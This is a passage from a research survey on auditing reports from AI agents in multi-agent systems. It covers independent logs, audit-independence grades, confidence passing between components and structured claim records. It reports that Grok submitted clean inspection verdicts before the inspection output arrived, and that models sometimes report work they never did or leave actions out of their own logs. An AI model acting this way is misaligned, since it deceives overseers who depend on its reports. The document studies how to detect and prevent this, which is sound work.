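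According to the tool log, Grok issued commands to inspect the recording, waited less than a second, and submitted a clean verdict before the output arrived. The contract required a rationale for every clean verdict, which could lead Grok to write one for an inspection that had not taken place. This may be a quirk of how one model worked with one piece of software, but a coordinator that received only the reports would have had no reason to treat them differently from a careful auditor's.

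Self-reports also misled coordinators in one of the simulated workflows. Three agents described their own ability to review a contract, and a coordinator chose among them. Only the legal agent could open the company policies needed for the review, but the coordinator chose another agent in 149 of 240 runs. In the baseline condition, it chose wrongly in 23 of 30 runs. Giving it a registry of verified capabilities reduced the error rate by 23 percentage points, and relaxing its deadline reduced it by 57 points, so reliance on self-description was only part of the problem.

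Adding fields did not reliably help either. In a workflow about a customer discount, Ma and colleagues gave the sales record extra fields for the approver. The final email misstated the approval in 12 of 30 runs, compared with 9 of 30 without the fields. The agents also sent more emails with the extra fields (25 instead of 21), so the error rate per email hardly changed, at 48% with the fields and 43% without. The researchers suggest that agents may take a filled-in approver field as evidence that someone has completed the review.

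### The case for records the component cannot write

If a component can submit a valid report on work it skipped, an auditor needs records from elsewhere. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts the rules that professional auditors use when they check a company's statements. Before anyone examines the evidence, the parties have to fix four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
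- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

"Our agent is safe" fails this test before an auditor has opened a single log.

A claim that every action followed a policy is much easier to contradict than to support. The auditor marks it *contradicted* if the records establish one violation, and *supported* only if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each action complied. Otherwise, the auditor marks it *undecidable* and names the missing record.

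Zhao then sets out three conditions for support. The first is coverage, which means that something must rule out an unrecorded violation. This is usually a record of every action, written by something other than the audited party. The second is that an approval must be bound to the details of the action. For example, approving "the upgrade" does not count as approving a particular version of a particular file.

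The third condition separates completeness from integrity. Engineers often protect a log with signatures and a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so that later changes show up. These methods protect existing entries but don't show whether an entry was never written. Zhao cites a recent preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in records of agents' work. A hash chain over the agent software's log of its own activity flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

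A component's own log can't confirm that it downloaded only approved packages. Suppose it downloads only approved packages one week, and the next week downloads the same packages plus an unapproved one that it leaves out of its log. The two logs are identical, so any rule based only on the log must give both weeks the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong for the second week and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

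Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Auditable Agents*. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events the log contains. For example, a log of ten thousand downloads without version numbers can't show whether the component downloaded the approved version.

### One claim checked against the upgrade records

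Suppose the company that runs the shop states that "an engineer approves every package our test component uses". To make this checkable, the company narrows it to the claim that every package the test component downloaded in the first week of October complied with rule U-2, version 1. Under that rule, an engineer must first approve the package's name, exact version and fingerprint (a code computed from the file that changes if the file does).

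Three logs are relevant to the claim. The component writes one, the approval server records what engineers approve, and the company's package server records every download, because all downloads must pass through it. The table adapts Zhao's worked example about emails.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The settings show that the approval step is switched on, and the auditor has no logs yet | Claim undecidable | Settings do not record downloads |
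| Version 5.0.0: all three logs agree on version and fingerprint, and the approval came first | This download complied | The claim still needs a match for every other download |
| Version 5.0.1: the package server recorded the download, and the component logged "engineer confirmed in chat", but the complete approval log lists only 5.0.0 | Claim contradicted | Approval of 5.0.0 does not cover 5.0.1, and the component wrote the chat note itself |
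| A payment add-on: the package server recorded the download, but the approval server lost that hour's log in a disk failure | This download undecidable | An engineer may have approved it |
| The component's signed log lists three downloads, and the package server lists four from the same account | Fourth download undecidable | An engineer may have used the account, so the auditor needs a record of which machine made the request |

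The download of 5.0.1 is enough to settle the claim. Without it, the auditor could not decide the claim until they could match every download to an approval. The same method would have caught the faulty security report. If the claim had been "the component searched under every name in the maintainers' listing", a complete query log with no entry for "example-cart-core" would have contradicted it.

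A verdict of "undecidable" could reward a company for losing its logs. Zhao therefore says the auditor should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure, but not as a violation that may never have happened. The coordinator can discard the add-on, get a fresh approval, and download it again with both logs running, without waiting for a better verdict.

The proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never records an action it did not take, and that the independent writers are accurate. The first assumption does not always hold for language models, which sometimes report work they have not done. An entry in the component's own log should therefore count as proof of an action only if another record confirms it. Zhao uses an invented case and has not tested the method on a running system.

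### What outside records cost

Independent records need software that sits between the component and everything it acts on. Nian and colleagues report measurements for one such program, Aegis. Aegis intercepts each tool call before the call runs, scans its contents, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed, hash-chained record of each decision.

| Measurement | Result |
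|---|---|
| Median delay per call, over 1,000 calls | 8.3 ms |
| Delay that 95% of calls stayed within | 14.7 ms |
| Delay that 99% of calls stayed within | 23.1 ms |
| Harmless calls wrongly flagged | 1.2% of 500 |
| Prepared attacks blocked | 48 of 48 |

A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible. The false alarms could matter more, since at that rate a component that makes a thousand calls a day would trigger about twelve of them daily. The figures also leave out storage, the work of connecting the program to existing systems, and the time people spend on held calls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with privacy rules that limit what a company may keep, and that all their evidence comes from tools they built themselves. Zhao is one of the paper's authors, so the two papers don't provide independent support for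 each other.

Aegis reliably records which component made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation that led to it. It could show that the test component fetched version 5.0.1, but it might not show whether the coordinator's instruction specified a version.

Reconstructing events afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them as they happen. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. It attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly in ordinary tests, but only 22–24% after the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The method also requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a closed model usually lack.

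### How independent the checker is

A coordinator might ask a second model to review the security report. How much the review adds depends on what the two models share and what the reviewer can see. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales and use the lowest as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | Who could have altered the evidence |
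|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | Same model, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | The operator or the model's provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | At most a cloud host | Nobody undetected once an outside witness has the record's fingerprint, though the provider could invent it beforehand |
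| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No learned component, or a fixed program does the key checks | Only someone who compromises the secure hardware that produced it |

If the company runs a second copy of the same model on the security report alone, the audit gets 1, 0 and 0, so its grade is 0. The second copy might well overlook the old package name too. A short script that compares the searched names with the maintainers' listing does not share this blind spot, but any error in the version of the listing that both the script and the model read would still affect it.

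Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how little a similar reviewer might add. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of the misses by two agents from the same model family have a shared cause. Both agents then miss about 9.01% of all faults. If the first agent has missed a fault, the chance that the second catches it is

$$1 - \frac{0.0901}{0.10} \approx 0.099$$

They also assume that an internal audit team reports 60% of what its agent catches, so the audit reveals 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%, of the faults the first agent missed. This figure applies to the two kinds of fault that leave a trace in ordinary logs. The share is zero for the other two kinds, which need tamper-evident records. All of these inputs are assumptions, and other values they consider give results from 2.0% to 15.7%, so the calculation illustrates the danger of shared blind spots but does not measure it.

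The lowest grade also hides large differences between audits. In the same model, audits with grade 1 catch anywhere from no faults, in the worst case, to 52% of them, so the protocol requires auditors to publish all three grades.

Even top-graded evidence can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the tool that fetched them. A signature on such a reading would be valid but would cover only the first part of the page. They therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from, and what it left out. Such a record would show whether the security component searched the whole vulnerability database or only its first page.

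The US standards agency NIST is developing a checker that sits between the two positions. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes a project in which a research agent writes a report with citations, and separate automated "probes" test each citation against documents that people have selected. They check whether the source supports the claim, whether the text conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. Each verdict goes into an audit trail with its reasons.

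The faulty security report would fail on the last of these questions. But the probes are also language models, so they can share blind spots with the agent they check. The May 2026 project page has no accuracy figures.

### Joining records from different writers

With several writers, an auditor has to establish that their records concern the same action. Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose a method in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They divide the record into four questions: whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules. Different parties can answer each question, and every answer carries the same fingerprint of the action:

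$$\text{digest} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\text{action}))$$

JCS puts the description of the action into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and SHA-256 turns the result into a short code. An approval for "download example-cart-core 5.0.0" and a log entry for "download example-cart-core 5.0.1" would have different codes, so a program comparing them could detect that the approval doesn't cover the download. This is a practical way to meet Zhao's condition that approvals be bound to details.

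Matching codes show only that two records describe the same action. Mih and colleagues state that a match does not prove truth, authorisation or completeness. They also distinguish records that an interested party signs and keeps from records registered with an outside service. Registration lets someone who trusts neither the agent nor its operator confirm what the record contained at the time. Their design does not address a party that refuses to record its actions.

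The draft is an early version (00), dated 5 July 2026. It is an individual submission with no formal standing as an IETF standard, and it expires on 6 January 2027 unless replaced. Only the part on human authorisation has detailed text, and the other three are placeholders.

### Which fields each can fill

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when the surrounding system fills in a field instead of the component. An assistant passed an employee's question to a specialist agent, which could read confidential records that the employee was not allowed to see. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist had a way to ask what the employee was allowed to see, but never used it for that.

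The researchers then had a trusted program add the employee's identity and permitted fields to each request, using data from the running system and the access policy. In 20 new runs, nothing leaked. When the assistant put this kind of information in its question, the program rejected the request. The result comes from one model that was not among the ten in the first test, and 20 runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 16%. Even so, it is good evidence for having the system, rather than the component, fill in a field when the system already has the answer.

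Applied to the library report, this gives the following division.

| Field | Who should write it | What the other side can add |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Component | The coordinator sets the question |
| Scope | System, from the file actually in use | The component notes limits that a version number does not express |
| Date and identifier | System | Nothing |
| Basis (observed, inferred or relayed) | Component | The log can show that a supposed observation never took place |
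| Evidence | Component chooses the passage and marks whether it supports the claim | The system keeps the copy and confirms the quotation, and a separate checker judges its relevance |
| Provenance | System | The component explains why it chose those inputs |
| Confidence | Component | The system adds the component's past accuracy |
| Checks | System, from the tool log | The component explains what the results mean |
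| Residuals | Component | The system adds required checks that do not appear in the log |
| Risk flags | Both | The system applies fixed triggers, and the component raises dangers that no rule covers |

If a report and a log disagree about an event, the coordinator should follow the log, provided the log is complete for that period. Grok's clean verdicts would fail this comparison because the log shows that the inspection results arrived too late for the model to use them. If the log has a gap, the coordinator should treat the event as undecided and repeat the check if it can.

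This rule can't settle disputes over judgment. A log can show that the security component read line 14 of the firewall rules before it gave a probability of 0.6, but not whether 0.6 was a reasonable estimate. Running the attack would show only whether it succeeds on the test copy, and either result is compatible with 0.6. To find out whether the component's probabilities are reliable, someone has to compare many of them with what happened.

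## Can a confidence number carry uncertainty from one component to the next?

Even if the component's probability of 0.6 is reliable, the coordinator can learn little from it about what caused the doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the interface between components, which usually passes on a decision without the component's doubt about it. The paper proposes sending part of the model's internal state along with the decision. This is a third approach, distinct from sending a statement by the component or a log of what it did.

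### How a near-tie comes to look like a firm choice

Suppose the security component has found three possible names for the library and has to search the vulnerability database under one of them. The table shows two states it might be in, with probabilities from an example by Shi and colleagues.

| Package name | Firm choice | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| example-cart | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| example-cart-core | 0.03 | 0.34 |
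| examplecart | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In both cases the component searches for "example-cart 5.0". Shi and colleagues write $\pi$ for the probabilities and $\Phi$ for the interface, which keeps only the most probable option:

$$\pi_1 \neq \pi_2, \qquad \Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2)$$

Because different states lead to the same query, nothing that the next component works out from the query alone can tell them apart. *Entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, gives an idea of how much is lost:

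$$H(\pi) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

The entropy is 0.23 for the firm choice and 1.10 for the near-tie, which is almost the maximum for three options. Once only the query remains, the entropy is zero in both cases.

A doubtful decision can then reach the next component as a well-formed query, answer or field, and that component trusts it more than it should. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*. In the near-tie, the search under the old name finds nothing, so the coordinator approves the upgrade based on a name to which the component gave a 36% chance. An auditor can't recover that probability later, because the log contains only the query. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, likewise argues that later governance can't restore a signal that disappeared between two components.

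The argument applies only when the component has doubts. If the component never considered the new name, it had no near-tie to report, so the coordinator still needs the list of required checks.

### Why one number may not be enough

In the package-name example, the coordinator could have told the two cases apart if the component had attached 0.95 or 0.36 to its query, so the example doesn't show that a single number is insufficient. Shi and colleagues object that a number doesn't give the reason for the doubt or indicate which remedy fits.

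Two claims might each have a probability of 0.6, one because a website timed out and the other because nobody told the component which payment add-ons the shop uses. The coordinator should retry the first check but ask a person about the second. Both kinds of doubt are common. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classifies decision steps in recorded customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. In 3,880 steps, the agent needed to look up records or other evidence, and in 2,075 it needed the user to state an intention or preference.

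A confidence number can also change meaning as it passes between components. Two components later, the 0.6 for a successful attack on the test copy may be treated as the chance that the upgrade is unsafe. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend tracking what each uncertainty signal is about, whose uncertainty it expresses, who acts on it and for which decision.

### Three ways to pass on internal doubt

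As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, from which it produces each word. *Latent uncertainty* is Shi and colleagues' name for the information about doubt that these states contain and the output leaves out. They describe three ways to attach it to a handoff, each of which passes on more than the one before:

1. A *probe*, which is a small program trained on examples, reads the hidden states and estimates how uncertain the model is. Its output is easy to use, but it is a single number again.
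2. An encoder turns the doubt into a few lists of numbers, and the system adds them to the next model's input alongside the ordinary text. These additions don't correspond to words.
3. The system passes some of the first model's internal state directly to the second, for instance from its *key-value cache*, where a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed.

Shi and colleagues consider confidence scores and written reasons adequate when the risk is simple or easy to put into words.

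### What the experiments measured

To test the idea, the researchers gave Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, questions from HotpotQA that require facts from several sources. The model wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. They sampled 20 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and labelled the model uncertain when the answers varied widely. A separate predictor then tried to recover that label from what the model passed on. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random uncertain case above a random stable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

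| What the model passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and hidden-state information | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a related analysis of 600 questions, the model was highly uncertain on 79% of them, with little difference between easy and hard questions. If the predictor's test used the same threshold, a predictor that always guessed "uncertain" would have been about as accurate as one that read the written description.

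A bigger problem with using this result against single numbers is that the label is itself a single number, the entropy of the 20 answers. A component that sampled 20 answers and reported their entropy would score perfectly on this test. The experiment shows that hidden states gave a better estimate of the uncertainty than the score Shi and colleagues passed on, but not that a better score would fail.

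*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates three requirements for useful communication: the format must preserve the necessary information, the sender must select the right evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. The predictor test covers only the first. Shi and colleagues also report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the next component for every model they compared. This is a reason to send even a simple signal, but they don't explain what the signal was or how they measured overconfidence. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) uses a more direct measure, looking for cases where a component answers correctly by itself but switches to a wrong answer after reading another component's message.

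A follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, tests whether the recipient gives better answers. The first component saw part of the evidence, such as the opening third of a passage. It passed on its candidate answers, each with a probability and 64 internal numbers. The second component saw the remaining evidence and revised the probabilities. On one statistics question, the first component gave 92% to a wrong answer and 5% to the right one. After a worked solution and a check of that solution arrived, the right answer's probability rose to 87%.

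The researchers also tried two readable handoffs with the same model, Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | First component alone | Probabilities only | 128-token summary of its evidence | With internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no, several facts) | 65.2% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
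| MMLU mathematics | 89.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

The internal numbers did best on all four sets, but the short summary achieved 57% to 78% of their advantage over probabilities alone. On BoolQ, the remaining gap was 1.5 percentage points, smaller than the margin of about 2.3 points around the system's accuracy in the main experiment. With the internal numbers, the system used 61% fewer tokens on average than a rival method that keeps written confidence and explanations in memory and reflects on them.

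### What auditors would lose

Companies that use closed models can't normally use any of these methods, because all three need access to hidden states. Even when a company has access, one model may not be able to use another's internal numbers. In the *LProp* experiments, Shi and colleagues fitted the system to each model separately, and they warn that these numbers are not interchangeable even between models that share an answer format. Researchers can train a translator between two models. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) used such translators for three pairs of models, all from the Qwen family. A company that buys components from several suppliers would need a translator for each pair of models that exchanges results, and probably new ones after an update.

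An investigator who opened the stored record would find lists of numbers. If she still had both models, she could rerun the handoff, but the numbers wouldn't show her that the component had hesitated between package names. Corruption would also be hard to spot, whereas a nonsensical sentence in a report would at least look odd to a reader. When *LProp* replaced the internal numbers with random noise, the second component still got 258 of the 314 mathematics questions right, 23 fewer than the first component had managed alone.

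The probe is the easiest of the three to reconcile with an audit. The surrounding software takes the reading, so the component can't omit it, and the report can store it as an ordinary number beside a written reason. Shi and colleagues recommend pairing internal states with readable summaries or rules for recovery when people need to inspect the handoff.

### Readable alternatives

The component could list its leading options with their probabilities. This would show the near-tie, and the coordinator could search under all three names with almost no extra work. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses a prompt that makes a model give a fixed number of different answers instead of one. The list should also have an entry for "something else", since the *LProp* system can never recover an answer that the first component left out.

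Probabilities without reasons may have little effect, however. On HotpotQA, the *LProp* system that received only probabilities gave slightly fewer correct answers than the first component alone. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found a similar pattern with three commercial models that judged in turn whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts. The researchers showed the first model ten slanted comments and measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far the later models' judgments moved from what their own evidence implied.

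The shift was 0.097 when each model passed on its judgment, confidence and written reason, 0.067 with the reason alone, and only 0.021 with the judgment and confidence alone. Written reasons carried bad influence as well as useful doubt. They were also not fully transparent, since only 4.9% of the first model's reasons repeated a claim from the comments.

A recipient can learn to rely on a confidence number. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the researchers took a trained system and altered the first agent's confidence number, and the second agent's accuracy fell. When they marked the number as unavailable, the second agent judged the content instead and kept its accuracy. This supports the rule of entering "not reported" for a missing value.

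Sampling gives the coordinator counts, which are more concrete than a probability. Instead of reporting 0.6, the security component could report that 12 of 20 runs concluded that an outsider could exploit the flaw. Those counts can be checked against the logs, although 20 runs take far more computation than one and may all share the same mistake. The report should keep the counts, because a summary can hide the doubt. For example, one threshold that Shi and colleagues used for high uncertainty requires entropy of at least half the maximum for 20 answers. An even split on a yes-or-no question reaches only 23% of that maximum, though it is the most uncertain result such a question can produce.

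Labelling the type of doubt helps if the label changes what happens next. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested this on 310 forecasts of whether deaths in an armed conflict would rise sharply. It scored each version by F1, which falls with missed escalations and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

| What the model did after its first forecast | F1 |
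|---|---|
| Reflected in general terms | 0.296 |
| Chose a type of doubt, but always applied the same remedy | 0.304 |
| Applied the remedy for a randomly chosen type | 0.338 |
| Applied the remedy for the type it had chosen | 0.379 |

The remedies included looking for more sources when evidence was thin and favoring recent evidence when reports from different dates conflicted. The differences between these versions were not statistically significant on the main model, Llama-3.3-70B, though the gain from using different remedies was significant on GPT-4o. The experiment had one model revise its own forecast, so it's only indirect evidence about handoffs.

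Other formats break down uncertainty differently. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent report several separate uncertainty scores at each step. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) has each agent state the assumption its answer depends on most and one thing another solver should check. The second format is probably more useful to a coordinator because it suggests what to do.

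None of these studies compares ranked options, sampled answers and typed reasons at the same handoff. Since they are cheap to combine, the security component could attach an entry like this to its query, with 2% set aside for names it hasn't thought of:

```json
{
  "decision": "search the database for example-cart 5.0",
  "alternatives": [
    {"name": "example-cart", "probability": 0.36},
    {"name": "example-cart-core", "probability": 0.34},
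    {"name": "examplecart", "probability": 0.28},
    {"name": "something else", "probability": 0.02}
  ],
  "method": "model's own estimate",
  "type_of_doubt": "conflicting sources",
  "reason": "The release notes and the package listing use different names.",
  "remedy": "search under every listed name"
}
```

The coordinator can now request the two missing searches and find the flaw. The 0.36 alone would have indicated that the query was doubtful, but not that the package name was the problem.

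## Do structured fields keep claims intact as they are passed on?

The security component's note about the two package names helps only if it reaches later components intact. If each component summarises the previous one's report, "the release notes and the package listing use different names" may become "naming is inconsistent" or disappear. Sending each claim in its own field, with its source and status attached, might prevent this. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) compared that method with plain text in chains of five agents.

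### Five agents in a row

The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Cao and Dou kept only those labelled "not enough info", meaning that the Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Each agent was a single call to a small open model with no memory of earlier calls. Its task was to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent, but it received no new evidence to verify the claim with, so the best it could do was pass the claim on unchanged.

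In the text-only chains, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the others, it received a record with the claim, its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return the claim and these details in JSON. The researchers used five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model in its own chain and all five in one mixed chain, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Each claim went through every chain three times, with a different random seed each time.

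A separate classifier then compared each output with the original claim in both directions. If the original were "Version 5.0 drops the sales-tax function", the five possible labels would work like this:

| Label | Output implies original | Original implies output | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes | "The sales-tax function is gone from version 5.0" |
| Expanded | Yes | No | "Version 5.0 drops the sales-tax function because few shops used it" |
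| Contracted | No | Yes | "Version 5.0 drops a function" |
| Drifted or lost | No | No | "Shops should review their tax settings" |
| Contradicted | Conflicts with it | Conflicts with it | "Version 5.0 keeps the sales-tax function" |

Cao and Dou tuned the classifier on 145 outputs that a language model had labelled and a person had corrected, but they don't report how accurate it became. They also measured the share of each output's factual statements that neither the original claim nor the supplied evidence supports. Their last measure of change, *semantic drift*, uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If $e(C_0)$ is the embedding of the original claim and $e(C_i)$ that of the output of agent $i$, the drift is

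$$SD_i = 1 - \cos(e(C_0), e(C_i))$$

A drift of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction. After the fifth agent, the results were as follows.

| Measure | One model, text only | One model, record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
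| Contradicted | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |
| Unsupported share of output | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

When a single model handled the text throughout, most of the damage came at the first agent, after which only 74.73% of outputs were still equivalent. In the mixed chain, 79.27% were still equivalent after three agents, but only 41.60% after the fourth, Mistral. Testing only the first three handoffs would have given a developer little warning of this drop.

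The records attached to the claims were preserved less well than the claims themselves. Cao and Dou counted an output's provenance as complete if the output was valid JSON, contained a claim, and correctly reproduced the support status, source, evidence and transmission history. In the mixed chain, four of the models did this in at least 99.67% of outputs, but Mistral did so in only 64.60%. Mistral kept the claim's meaning in 95.80% of outputs, so many of them had an accurate claim but an error in the record. Granite scored 99.93% at the next stage, but the test compares each output with the record that the agent received, so this score doesn't mean that Granite corrected the earlier errors.

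### What the record may be doing

Much of the gain may come from copying. An agent summarising a paragraph will reword it, whereas the easiest way to fill a field called "claim" is to repeat the claim it received. In the first three stages of the mixed chain with records, every output was equivalent to the original and semantic drift was 0.000, which suggests that the models repeated the wording almost exactly. Cao and Dou did not test a record that contained only the claim field, so their experiment does not show whether the support status, source, evidence or history made any difference. They leave that question to future work.

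A coordinator often needs claims copied, but ordinary software does this better than a language model. If later components refer to a stored claim by its identifier, Mistral can't lose the source, because it doesn't have to copy the claim. On this reading, the experiment supports keeping the record in the surrounding system more than having every component rewrite it.

Copying also preserves mistakes. None of the agents checked whether a claim was true, so "No known vulnerability affects version 5.0" could have passed through all five stages unchanged even if it was false. Some of the contradictions in the text-only chains may have been corrections by a model that knew the facts. Cao and Dou point out that an output that contradicts an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, but they score every such change as a failure to preserve the claim.

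The mixed chain ran in only one order, so its results can't fully separate Mistral's behaviour from the effect of its position in the chain. In the text-only version, three other models had already reworded the claims before Mistral saw them. Position is a much weaker explanation in the version with records, where the claims had hardly changed by the time they reached Mistral and the main difference was a longer history.

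### Prose that improves on the way

All five models in that experiment were small, and a common objection to structured reports is that a capable model can just read prose. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied larger models that exchanged free text. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and black holes, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. They split the answers into single claims and used reference facts and a judging model to score each claim from 0 to 1 for lack of factual support.

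In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so the answers contained less unsupported material. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Part of the improvement reflects which model went last. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and LLaMA always went last, since their averages exactly match those for the first and third positions. In runs with other orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, compared with 0.418 when it went first, so seeing the other models' answers seems to have helped it. The scores are rough, however, since the paper gives a retrieval-based comparison method 0.333 in one table and 0.352 in another.

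Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| An error survived | 21.3% |
| An error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The claim disappeared | 11.4% |
| An error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or needlessly removed a factual claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

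Corrections were far more common than amplified errors, which is good evidence that prose does not always degrade when agents pass it on. The agents in this study had an advantage over those in Cao and Dou's text-only chains because they could reread the question and every earlier answer. A coordinator can give agents the same access whatever format it uses.

The study didn't include a structured version for comparison, so it can't show whether fields would have done better. The 11.4% of claims that disappeared are a reason to think they might have. If each claim has an identifier, a program can list the claims that went in and check what happened to each, and a component has to reject a claim explicitly to drop it.

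### Readable reports on failing evidence

A record can also arrive intact after the evidence behind it has deteriorated. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) examined this with 60 cases based on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Each case had four versions of the evidence: the full version, a compressed one that lost details, one with parts missing, and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 processed each version in three stages, first making a decision, then auditing the evidence and the decision, and finally handling any escalation. Of the 720 calls, 713 left a usable record.

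Rahman recorded whether each output was schema-valid (labelled "readable" in the table below). He counted a stage as successful if the output was readable and the model had also answered positively in a field for its judgment of validity.

| Evidence | Readable decisions | Readable audits | Readable escalations | Successes among all readable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51% | 52% | 42% | 85 of 85 |
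| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0 of 142 |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0 of 108 |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0 of 135 |

Readability went up in every comparison with the full evidence, while success fell to zero. Rahman expresses the gap as a *reliability-layer divergence*:

$$\text{RLD} = \Delta \text{PV} - \Delta \text{ESR}$$

Here $\Delta \text{PV}$ is the change in the share of readable outputs and $\Delta \text{ESR}$ is the change in the share of successes, for the same cases at the same stage. At the decision stage, compressing the evidence raised the share of readable outputs by 0.339 and lowered the share of successes by 0.508, a divergence of 0.847. Someone monitoring only schema validity would have concluded that the system had improved.

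The rise in readability may be specific to this setup. Barely half of the outputs were readable even with full evidence, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the three increases for evidence with missing parts were small enough to be chance. Rahman does not claim that bad evidence improves formatting. Unreadable output was the largest problem in the system, spoiling 143 of the 240 three-stage sequences, including 40 with full evidence. Constrained generation should prevent most such failures.

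The zeros also reflect the model's own judgments, since no person checked the outputs. A stage "failed" when the model declined to call its result valid, which is what a coordinator would want it to do when the evidence is damaged. One field completely separated the 85 readable outputs based on full evidence from the 385 based on damaged evidence, which the schema check could not do. The separation is so complete that the prompts may have revealed which version the model had received. Rahman did not release the prompts, so outsiders can't check.

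The audit stage flagged a problem in all 141 readable outputs on damaged evidence, although 6 of them also carried a mark for false assurance. But the escalation stage then recovered none of its 112 readable cases. Rahman observes that a monitoring component may lack the evidence or the authority to fix what it finds, and he did not test an escalation stage that could search for more evidence or call in a person. If a page of the vulnerability database is missing, the coordinator has to fetch it, because passing the same incomplete record to another model won't restore it.

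### What formatting costs the answer

Another objection is that a component may solve a problem less well if it has to produce structured output, such as valid JSON, while working on it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured this on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, separating the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it through constrained generation. The table shows average accuracy across JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, in percentage points, for some of the paper's ten models.

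| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
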